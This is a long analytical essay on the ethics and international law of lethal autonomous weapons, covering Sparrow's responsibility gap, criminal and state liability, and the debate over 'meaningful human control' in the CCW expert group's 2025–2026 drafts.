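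The figure of 15 may also be misleading, because it is a rate per 1,000 attacks and doesn't reflect how many attacks there are. Heyns argues that leaders may go to war more readily when they do not have to risk their own soldiers. If machines halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars two and a half times as frequent, total civilian deaths would rise by a quarter. Nobody knows the real numbers, and remotely piloted drones raise the same worry. But anyone who defends the machines because they save lives has to consider total deaths.

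### Missiles, tanks and people

None of the objections applies when the Phalanx gun shoots down an incoming missile, because the missile has nobody inside to consider or spare, and the gun's software does not need a reason to kill. The argument from saved lives is also strongest here, because the sailors might die while an officer deliberated. Asaro treats missile defences as a borderline case that a ban could exempt. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack only objects, but restrict it for lethal ones.

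All three objections apply to a weapon that hunts individual soldiers, and the military need for speed is often weaker, since a man filling water bottles will be there for a few minutes. A remote pilot could attack him from safety. In response to Arkin's hopes, Asaro argues that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger and so removes much of the fear that leads them to make mistakes. Jamming would weaken the case for remote pilots, because an army that cannot use them may have to choose between sending the machine and sending its own infantry.

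Tanks are harder to classify because a weapon that attacks them is aimed at an object but will usually kill the three or four people inside. Human Rights Watch's objection that algorithms "reduce people to data points" fits such a weapon poorly, because its target profile describes armour and engine heat. Asaro's requirement does apply, since nobody has considered the crew. Someone who accepts his argument must therefore support more than the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, because a crewman's life is worth as much as the life of the soldier at the river.

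Defenders of autonomous weapons have a similar difficulty. If it is acceptable to kill a tank's crew without considering them, because they are in a tank, defenders have to explain why it would be wrong for a machine to target policemen in peacetime with equal accuracy. They can say that war changes what people may do to each other, but then the machine's accuracy is not enough to justify the killing.

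### The dictates of public conscience

Opponents of the weapons have also looked for a legal basis for their moral objection, usually in the Martens clause. Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, during a dispute over how occupying armies should treat civilians who resisted them. Under the modern version in Additional Protocol I, people in cases no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

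Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause means. On the narrowest reading, it means only that conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. On a middle reading, it is a guide to interpreting unclear rules. On the broadest reading, public conscience can make a weapon unlawful by itself, and Heyns writes as if this were so. Schmitt replied in 2013 that the clause is a fallback for gaps in the law, and that treaties and custom already regulate autonomous weapons in some detail.

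Nuclear weapons are a good test of the broad reading. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. Yet it found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaty law or custom, despite decades of public horror at them. If the clause did not produce a ban on nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to produce one on autonomous weapons. The clause can still support the case for a new treaty, because states can write a moral conviction into law even if the law does not already contain it.

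### What people tell pollsters

The broad reading would also require a way to find out what the public conscience dictates. In late 2018, the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 26 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. About 61% opposed using them in war, 22% supported it and the rest were unsure. Of those opposed, 66% were concerned that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% were concerned that the weapons would be unaccountable.

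These answers show that many people share the moral objection. But the question did not describe a machine that makes fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers, so the poll does not show how many would still object to such a machine. The campaign against killer robots commissioned the poll, although the question was fairly neutral.

Survey answers change when the question gives a reason for having the weapons. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz published two US survey experiments in 2016. People were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that earlier surveys had asked about the weapons without context, and he advised against overconfidence about what the public thinks of an unfamiliar technology.

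His results are a problem for Sparrow, who relies on public revulsion as evidence of a shared convention. If people drop their objection once their own side benefits, the objection may be only a weak preference. But people under threat also become more willing to accept torture, and few would conclude from this that torture is respectful. Conscience is supposed to restrain people even when breaking a rule would help them, so a survey taken in those circumstances may measure fear as well as conviction.

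### The Holy See and other religious voices

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, has opposed autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks for years. In a 2024 statement, it described growing public concern as a "conscience publique" (public conscience) that states cannot ignore, which echoes the Martens clause.

Pope Leo XIV has since made the subject one of his main themes. In December 2025, he called delegating life-and-death decisions to machines a "destructive betrayal" of the principles of humanism, as Vanguard's *Pope warns over use of AI in the military* (2025) reported. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, in which he demands that the decision to use lethal force remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". He also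 rules out delegating that decision to "opaque or automated processes", a phrase that could also cover decision-support software whose output an officer merely confirms.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo asked the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards a ban, according to UNN's *Machines are tools*. UA.News' *Pope Leo XIV urges human control over AI weapons and borders* also reports his warning that a person on a target list could become a mere data entry.

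Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) quotes a Vatican representative as saying that when machines become the combatants, human moral judgement and the burden of responsibility disappear, which lowers the threshold for conflict. The objection about moral judgement repeats the dignity argument, and greater accuracy would not answer it. Whether the weapons make war more likely is a factual question.

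Human Rights Watch notes that Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined a 2023 statement calling for urgent action against killer robots. The objection therefore does not depend on Catholic doctrine, though the statement is not evidence of how many believers share it.

According to The Catholic Herald (2025), Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, argues that a machine can make a "choice" but that a "decision" is a human act that involves weighing ethical considerations such as dignity. This distinction may be the Vatican's most useful contribution to the philosophical debate. It allows him to accept that software selects targets, perhaps very accurately, while denying that the software does what a conscientious soldier does. A defender of the weapons could accept the distinction and still ask why every killing needs its own decision, since a gunner who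 fires on a trench makes only one decision for everyone in it.

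## Who answers for an unlawful attack by a machine

Almost twenty years before the Vatican warned that responsibility disappears when machines do the fighting, Sparrow (2007) gave a secular version of the warning in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its sensors work and its orders are clear. It bombs them because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that a massacre would frighten the rest of the enemy. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should be tried when there is no pilot.

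He concluded that there is nobody, and that armies therefore may not use such a weapon:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The programmer cannot fairly answer for them, because he could neither predict nor control what the machine did.
3. The commander cannot either, because his orders did not determine what it did.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
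5. Using the machine is therefore wrong.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a wrongful harm that no one can fairly be held responsible for. Sparrow thought people could still fairly be held responsible for harm done by the weapons of 2007. He compared those weapons to other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray, so on his view the crew of a Harpy answers for what the weapon hits. His argument for a responsibility gap concerns later machines that learn from experience and act on something like their own goals.

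### Whether every wrongful death needs a culprit

Sparrow defends the first premise on grounds of respect and deterrence. If nobody answers for killing an enemy, the army has treated him "like vermin", and his relatives never learn who killed him or why. Courts also cannot deter war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Human Rights Watch (2015) adds that convicting a guilty individual gives victims some satisfaction and helps to avoid collective blame.

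But people already die in war without anyone being at fault. A shell may have a hidden defect, or a family may walk into a building that scouts had watched for days. Sparrow accepts this, and his rule condemns only weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible for the casualties.

That makes the premise more plausible, but it also makes the conclusion depend on facts about each weapon. A machine that carried out 100 wrongful attacks would pass Sparrow's test if investigators traced 90 of them to carelessness, but would fail if they traced only ten to it.

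### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmer. The manufacturer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army took on the risk. And a machine that learns may do things its makers never taught it, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

He also compares the machines to child soldiers, who can make choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. They note that when the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that abducts children in central Africa, sends them to kill, hardly anyone doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are to blame. It is negligent to give a dangerous task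 to someone who isn't competent to do it, whether that is a child with a rifle or a learner driver alone in a car.

This is a good reply if the people who deployed the machine knew, or should have known, that it was not competent, but a weaker one if the machine had passed every reasonable test and then did something nobody could have foreseen.

Sparrow considers the argument that a commander should answer for using an autonomous weapon just as a gunner answers for deciding to fire, knowing that some shells land off target. Sparrow thinks it odd to treat a "smart" weapon as merely an inaccurate one. If the machine really chooses its own targets, he argues, it is unfair to punish the commander for its choice.

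But a commander can answer for taking a risk without answering for everything that follows. If he knows that a munition attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 times, he is responsible for exposing the people on a road to that risk, whether or not he was right to do so. Nobody then answers for the bombing as a deliberate massacre. This seems intolerable in Sparrow's example because he gave the aircraft a motive. When a recognition system misidentifies a bus as a radar truck, it has no such motive, so there is no deliberate massacre to answer for.

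In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. This account fits how armies work, but it can leave each person with too small a share of responsibility to justify serious punishment.

Sparrow considers punishing the machine itself by docking its wages, imprisoning it or destroying it. He argues that these would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it proved innocent. An army with such machines would have to care about their deaths as it does about soldiers' deaths, and would lose its main reason for building them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this premise, but nobody has shown that any existing weapon could suffer. By 2016, Sparrow accepted some constrained uses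 of autonomous weapons and based more of his argument on respect.

### An acceptable rate of failure

Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, but a different one from Sparrow's, and they find it acceptable. Their example is a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton truck brings it down, the driver is to blame. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the worst flood in 300 years destroys a bridge that met a sensible standard, nobody is to blame. They call this standard, the reliability a system ought to have, its tolerance level.

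For a weapon, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions the level was set for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Nobody would be to blame if everyone did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian.

The tolerance level could be absolute, so that every civilian death was somebody's fault. Simpson and Müller reject this, but they don't think saving lives overall is enough to justify a risk either. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death, and add a policy of their own, the last in this table:

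| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve every risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were. Under the fourth, everyone is safer, though not equally. Simpson and Müller argue that a robot force is morally permissible only if it resembles the fourth policy. It removes the risk to the army's own soldiers, but it must also put enemy civilians at less risk than a human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows.

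Simpson and Müller's argument depends on the robots being safer for those civilians. It also gives the relatives of a dead civilian no one to blame, which Sparrow would still call disrespectful. Simpson and Müller can argue that the relatives are owed compensation, because they think someone can owe it without being to blame, as when a properly tested drug harms a patient.

A tolerance level is also of little use in judging any single death. If the standard allows one wrong attack in 1,000, a weapon that meets it exactly still has a 5% chance of at least one wrong attack in its first 50. The chance of two or more is only about 0.1%, so an officer who keeps using the weapon after a second wrong attack can no longer blame bad luck.

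### What a war crime requires

A criminal court has to establish what a particular person did and their state of mind at the time. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) separates the two. A programmer may have helped to cause an attack, but is not legally responsible without intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to prove when the machine behaved unpredictably.

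Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict. Under Additional Protocol I, serious violations such as attacking civilians are crimes if a person commits them "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, ICC judges read this as excluding recklessness.

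| A commander who launches a munition that hits an ambulance | Yugoslavia tribunal | ICC's general rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it to hit ambulances | Guilty | Guilty |
| Did not want this, but knew it would happen | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew it might happen and accepted that | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Should have seen the risk, but did not | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Repeated use makes the second and third rows harder to tell apart. If a munition attacks the wrong vehicle once in 100 times, a commander who launches it once knows only that a mistake may happen. If he launches it 300 times, the chance of at least one mistake is 95%. A prosecutor could argue that he was aware that a mistake would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence could answer that he never knew that any particular launch would go wrong, and that he aimed each one at a lawful target.

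One way to close the gap would be to make negligence a war crime. There are precedents. In 1921, a German court convicted a captain of causing death through "culpable negligence" because he had wrongly believed he had orders to kill the enemy wounded, and a few states, including the Netherlands, allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) opposes this in *War Torts*. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that the rule, combined with command responsibility, would make every commander a war criminal. Prosecutors would do nothing or choose their defendants for political reasons. She also doubts that courts could confine the rule to autonomous weapons, since a careless airstrike can do as much harm.

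Her objection is strongest against an offence that covers any careless mistake. A narrower offence, such as knowingly launching a weapon with untested new software, would not make every commander a criminal.

### A subordinate that cannot commit a crime

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can also convict a superior who had effective control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The standard for the superior's state of mind is lower than for the crime itself, and the Rome Statute covers a military commander who "should have known" of the crimes.

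Crootof explains why command responsibility does not work when the subordinate is a machine. The doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, but a machine has no criminal intent. A commander also cannot punish a machine and may not be able to stop it in time. The Yugoslavia tribunal required that the commander have information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and it is unclear whether one robot's mistake would count as a warning about all robots of that model.

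A commander who deploys a weapon recklessly can therefore escape both forms of liability at the ICC. Suppose he sends a munition into a town, knowing that its software is untested. He is not directly guilty, because he knows only that it may hit civilians. The lower standard for commanders does not apply, because no subordinate has committed a crime. He might still be convicted elsewhere. Crootof regards the reckless use of an indiscriminate weapon in a city as an easy case for prosecution, and *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* points out that customary international law does not always match the Rome Statute.

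Some recent proposals would have judges extend existing doctrines. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate", so that developers, procurement officers and operators could count as its commanders. They also propose treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", which would make people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on it in ways that make unlawful results more likely. Their main examples, Israel's Lavender and Gospel (Habsora), are decision-support systems, so Scharf and Bazzy see the same accountability problem even where a person approves each strike.

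The second proposal would make the reckless commander liable. But the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and treating a machine as a digital subordinate is an analogy. Scharf and Bazzy could reply that this rule covers the definitions of crimes, not the ways of taking part in them. Even so, a developer who left the project two years ago has much less control over a weapon than an officer has over his troops.

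*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a presumption that shifts the evidentiary burden to people with superior responsibility, since they are better placed than victims to explain an opaque system. This seems fair when an army holds all the records. But the Rome Statute gives defendants a right not to bear the burden of proof, so the ICC could probably adopt the presumption only if the Statute were amended or the presumption were very narrow.

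### War torts

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even when no individual is guilty of a crime. It answers for serious violations of humanitarian law by its armed forces and owes full reparation, which may mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or apologising. A victim's government doesn't have to prove that any officer had a guilty mind.

Crootof proposes calling these violations "war torts" when a state is legally responsible for them. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the wrongdoer has to compensate the victim. Criminal law is meant to prevent the conduct it covers, while tort law lets people carry on useful but dangerous activities if they pay for the harm. Crootof thinks the use of autonomous weapons is such an activity. States decide which weapons to build and buy, and they can afford to compensate victims.

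Crootof also hopes the new name would make states more willing to accept responsibility. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran called the attack an atrocity and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, but in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. She infers that governments may object less to paying than to being called criminals.

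The case also shows how weak the remedy is. The families waited eight years and depended on their government to sue. A rich state might treat compensation as an ordinary cost of using the weapon. Compensation also does not give victims the condemnation of a guilty person, which Human Rights Watch wants for them.

State responsibility has a gap as well. A state owes reparation only if it has broken the law, and an attack that kills civilians through a reasonable mistake may be lawful. Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts* that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it. Tort law often handles such cases through strict liability, under which whoever creates a risk pays for the damage even if they took every precaution.

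### An ambulance after a software update

Suppose a munition that attacks radar trucks passed its legal review after making no wrong attacks in 3,000 trials with ambulances. The developer then retrains it to recognise a new truck. The new version makes one wrong attack in 500 trials, and the developer reports a failure rate of 0.2%, well within the contract's limit. The developer leaves out that only 20 of the trials involved ambulances and that the wrong attack was on one of them, a rate of 5%. The army's technical staff class the update as minor and install it without telling the legal reviewer. A week later, the munition destroys an ambulance, killing a patient and two medics.

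**The developer** is the most obviously at fault. Sparrow argues that a manufacturer can pass responsibility to the army by disclosing a weapon's limits, but this one disclosed an average that hid the limit that mattered. The ICC still cannot try the company, because it tries only individuals, and an engineer who wrote a careless report did not intend an attack on an ambulance. National courts might hear a negligence claim, though Human Rights Watch doubts that civil law offers victims enough. Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, asks more broadly who is responsible when private companies shape the use of force long before a battle.

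**The reviewer** approved a different version of the software. If nobody told him about the update, the staff who classed it as minor are at fault. If he had seen the report and not asked which trial had failed, he would share the blame. The American lawyer Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility" for such cases, under which officials would answer for foreseeable failures of the review process. Crootof objects that this is the same as criminal negligence.

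**The commander** relied on an approved weapon and a reassuring figure, so he has probably done nothing wrong. But if another unit had told him the day before that its munition had attacked an ambulance, he would be reckless to keep launching the same munition near the road. All copies run the same software, so one copy's mistake is a much stronger warning about the others than one soldier's crime is about his comrades.

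**The operator** was watching through the munition's camera and had six seconds to stop the attack. If he recognised the ambulance and chose to let the attack continue, he may be guilty of a war crime. If the picture was blurred or he needed ten seconds, he is not to blame. He is still an easy scapegoat, because he was the last person who could have intervened.

**The state** is in the weakest position. Its staff installed software without checking how it treated ambulances, which looks like a failure to take feasible precautions, since a few hundred more trials would probably have exposed the fault. Perhaps no single official deserves prison, but the state is answerable for their combined failures. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) similarly argues that wrong attacks are likely to result from linked errors by people and machines, so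 accountability has to cover the whole system.

So there may be no war criminal in this example, but there is no responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense either, because several people could have done better. There would be a gap if the developer had run 30,000 varied trials and reported every result, the reviewer had approved the new version, and the munition had still hit an ambulance in conditions nobody could reasonably have thought of. Only strict liability would then require anyone to pay compensation.

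### Responsibility and the December draft

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The provision applies throughout the weapon's life cycle, so it covers a developer's report and a decision to skip a review as well as the launch.

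It doesn't settle which of these people answers for the ambulance. Each remains responsible "in accordance with applicable international law", so the ICC would still require proof of intent and knowledge. Another paragraph would oblige states to ensure individual accountability, but again in accordance with their existing obligations, so read strictly it adds no new crime. It could still lead to disciplinary action, which requires much less than a war crimes trial.

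The draft's duty to investigate may matter more in practice. States would have to maintain effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. In the ambulance case, this would help only if investigators could obtain the developer's full trial records. Even then, an army might be reluctant to publish the findings.

In *Box V* (2026), a statement delivered in Geneva in March, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the sentence about machines but insisted that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. That is true of the operator, who cannot answer for an attack he had no real chance to stop. But the developer's fault would have been just as serious if the operator had had a full minute to decide.

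## What meaningful human control requires

The operator who had six seconds to stop the attack on the ambulance had some control over the munition, but perhaps too little to answer for what it did. In April 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, proposed the term "meaningful human control" for a sufficient level of control. It urged the British government to commit to such control over individual attacks. Roughly, the term means that people must understand and influence each use of force enough to answer for it.

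Heather Roff, an American political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 later explained the thinking behind the phrase "meaningful human control." Almost nobody accepts a machine that uses force under no human control at all. The word "meaningful" also excludes cases where someone presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to, without knowing what is going on, because that person isn't really in control.

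The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly after the first CCW meeting on the subject in 2014, partly because diplomats could use it to discuss what people should do before agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. It was also hard to oppose, since no government wanted to argue that human control need not be meaningful. The phrase didn't specify how much control was required, so states that wanted a ban and states that wanted to keep their ship defences could both use it.

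Campaigners also tied meaningful human control to existing law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argued that the proportionality test, which is applied case by case, requires human perception and judgment to inform the decision to use lethal force "in a specific instance", and that such control guarantees this.

### Four conditions

Roff and Moyes gave the phrase more content in a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva talks. On their account, people have meaningful control over an attack if:

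1. the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent;
2. its users have accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place where they are using it;
3. a person makes a timely judgement and acts on it, and somebody could still intervene in time;
4. people answer for the result.

An army has to meet these conditions before, during and after the attack, so it can lose control long before launch. In the ambulance example, the unchecked software update left the commander badly informed a week before he used the munition.

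A commander can be informed without following the mathematics of a neural network. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control. The draft provision it welcomed listed understandable interfaces, written instructions, and training in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do.

Timely intervention is harder to guarantee. Nobody can call back a bullet, and with many guided missiles the crew can't abort the attack after launch. In 2015, Horowitz and Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, warned against defining meaningful human control so strictly that weapons armies have used for decades would fail the test. Their definition requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, a properly tested weapon and trained operators. It doesn't require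 the ability to intervene after launch.

The size of an "attack" also matters. A person who approves the use of four munitions over one wood for 20 minutes can think about what is in the wood. If one approval covers 400 munitions along a whole front for a week, the person has approved a policy, and the word "individual" in Article 36's demand no longer limits what one approval can cover.

### Tracking and tracing

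*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offered a more theoretical account that started from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person controls an action if the process that produces it is his own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road controls the car in this sense, while a driver having a seizure does not.

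Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from a person to a system of people and machines, with two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One test is to change a fact those people would care about and see whether the machine's behaviour changes accordingly. The commander in the valley wants to destroy the radar because it threatens his aircraft, but he does not want to kill a busload of passengers. A munition that holds fire when a bus arrives tracks his concern for the passengers. If headquarters cancels the raid and the munition, having no radio link, strikes the radar anyway, it fails to track his reason for attacking.

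The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Typing a name on a launch screen, as in Arkin's responsibility advisor, does not satisfy the condition if that person has little idea how the weapon behaves.

On this account, having a person in the loop is not enough for control, and it isn't always necessary. An operator who approves strikes from a blurred image is in the loop, but he can't see what he cares about, so the strikes don't respond to it. Software that reliably holds fire near civilians may respond to his reasons better, even when he isn't supervising it.

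The account is less helpful when the people involved have different reasons. A designer may want the weapon to spare anyone who might be a civilian, while a commander wants it to win the battle. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later arranged these reasons on a scale, from an operator's immediate intention to the general norms of a society. This makes the conflict easier to describe, but somebody still has to decide whose reasons the weapon should follow. It is also unclear how much tracking is enough, since a weapon might respond correctly to a bus but not to a cyclist.

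Tracking and tracing may also be too weak for people who object to killing by machine on grounds of dignity. A weapon could satisfy both conditions even if nobody considered the particular soldier it killed. Human Rights Watch is stricter in this respect because it requires human judgment in each specific instance.

### Judgment without control

The US directive of January 2023 uses a different standard. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of one weapon, and that judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon.

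A commander can exercise all of his judgment before launch. If he studies the valley carefully and then releases a munition that nobody can recall, he has exercised judgment over the use of force, though he has no influence over what the munition does in the next two hours. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum level of judgment. The directive does require testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials, but those safeguards come from its other provisions, and a treaty that borrowed only the phrase would not include them.

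### Moving the word "human"

The experts in Geneva never agreed on the word "meaningful". The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, while "context-appropriate" allows close supervision in a town and almost none on the open sea. The draft still required control as well as judgement, which is more than the US directive does. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had also moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

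The July 2026 draft dropped "context-appropriate" and made clear that human judgment and control need not mean constant direct control. During the last week of talks, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". This changes the meaning, because "human" naturally describes both nouns in the old order but only "judgment" in the new one.

The United Nations transcript records what delegations thought the new order allowed. Israel said that joining the two ideas under "human" invited people to read the text as requiring ongoing human control over the machine. The United Kingdom said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law. Finland pointed out that every weapon passes a point after which nobody can abort the attack, though onboard software may still be able to. The new order makes it easier for a state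 to count such software as control. Pakistan objected that the wording could suggest a machine controlling itself, even though people set the area, duration and target profile.

In Human Rights Watch's 2026 statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Bonnie Docherty asked the group to add "human" to both words. The chair's proposal partly met this concern by specifying that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly".

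The same sentence raised a more important problem. It added the condition "provided they determine", based on the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with humanitarian law. Norway feared this would mean a decision before activation was always enough, even though the duty of constant care may require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished acting carefully from being able to act, and argued that a commander could satisfy the paragraph by making an honest prediction, whatever the weapon did next.

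Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, to mean that people must be able to apply their judgment to the weapon at any point where the law requires one. On this reading, people need not make a fresh judgment during a two-second burst of gunfire, but they probably must while a munition circles for two hours.

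The report the group adopted on 4 September 2026 requires "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the review conference's preparatory committee that the report also specifies how people exercise this control and judgment and lists relevant measures.

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye gave its interpretation that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Few would dispute the point about constant control. The ICRC had told the same meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

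Türkiye's point about new standards matters more, because if the phrase adds none, a state that believes it already complies would have nothing to change. But the ICRC also derives the need for control over effects from existing law, so Türkiye and the ICRC could agree that the phrase adds no new standard and still disagree about whether a particular munition is lawful.

These standards are easier to tell apart when applied to one weapon. Suppose the valley munition searches for two hours without a radio link, but its software holds fire if it detects an unexpected vehicle near the radar.

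| Standard | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The four conditions of Roff and Moyes | Probably not, because nobody can intervene for two hours |
| Tracking and tracing | Only partly, because it responds to a bus but not to the cancellation of the raid |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, if the commander's judgment at launch was good enough for that valley |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Perhaps, if the valley is quiet and the munition can disable itself |
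| "Control and human judgment" | Perhaps more easily, because the rule for holding fire can count as control |

The final text is also weaker on ethics. The December draft asked for "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command, but Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version cut this reference. UNODA (2026) lists a side event during the last week of talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The older phrase is still used outside the text. On 18 November, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

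### Six limits

Whatever the standard is called, armies have to apply it through practical limits on the weapon. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the group's 2023 report, which already called for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation. The December 2025 draft had six main limits:

1. **Target type:** what the weapon may attack.
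2. **Area:** where it may search and strike.
3. **Duration:** how long it stays active.
4. **Number of attacks:** how many times it may strike on its own.
5. **Deactivation:** whether people can switch it off in time, or whether it disables itself.
6. **Fixed mission:** whether the machine can significantly change its own mission parameters without a person.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin 2020) also includes measures that let people supervise the weapon and measures that change its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of an area. Evacuating a village can give people more control over the weapon's effects than any software setting.

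Some of these limits have gaps. The September draft let a person execute or authorise a substantial change of mission. Belgium pointed out that this person could be an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted the text to specify someone operating the system. Türkiye reads the provision on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions, including self-protection, within a mission that a person has authorised. That could be a large exception, because a machine that returns fire may attack someone its commander never considered.

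The chair had also proposed deleting the reference to the number of attacks, since the broader phrase "scale of operation" covers it. Norway wanted the reference restored because a cap on attacks forces the weapon to stop until somebody authorises more. The United States objected to requiring deactivation "in a timely manner", arguing that the law sets no abstract time limits. It preferred feasible measures to neutralise a weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose.

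It also matters whether all the limits are required or commanders can choose among them. The ICRC considers all the listed measures necessary, though their details vary with the attack. It stresses that several of them require only that the user be able to act, such as by switching the weapon off, not that he do so every time. Israel regards the list as examples of useful tools. On that view, a commander could omit a time limit or an off switch if he had another way to comply with the law.

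### A ship, a wood and a city

| Limit | Ship's missile defence | Tank-hunting munition | Swarm in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Fast objects flying towards the ship | Listed types of tank | People carrying weapons |
| Area | The air close to the ship | One wood that the enemy holds | Ten streets where people live |
| Duration | While the crew leaves it switched on | 20 minutes | Three hours |
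| Number of attacks | As many as there are missiles, until ammunition runs out | One for each munition | 50, one for each drone |
| Deactivation | A switch on board | A radio link, and a timer if the link fails | A radio signal to every drone |
| Fixed mission | Yes | Yes | No, because the drones share out streets among themselves |

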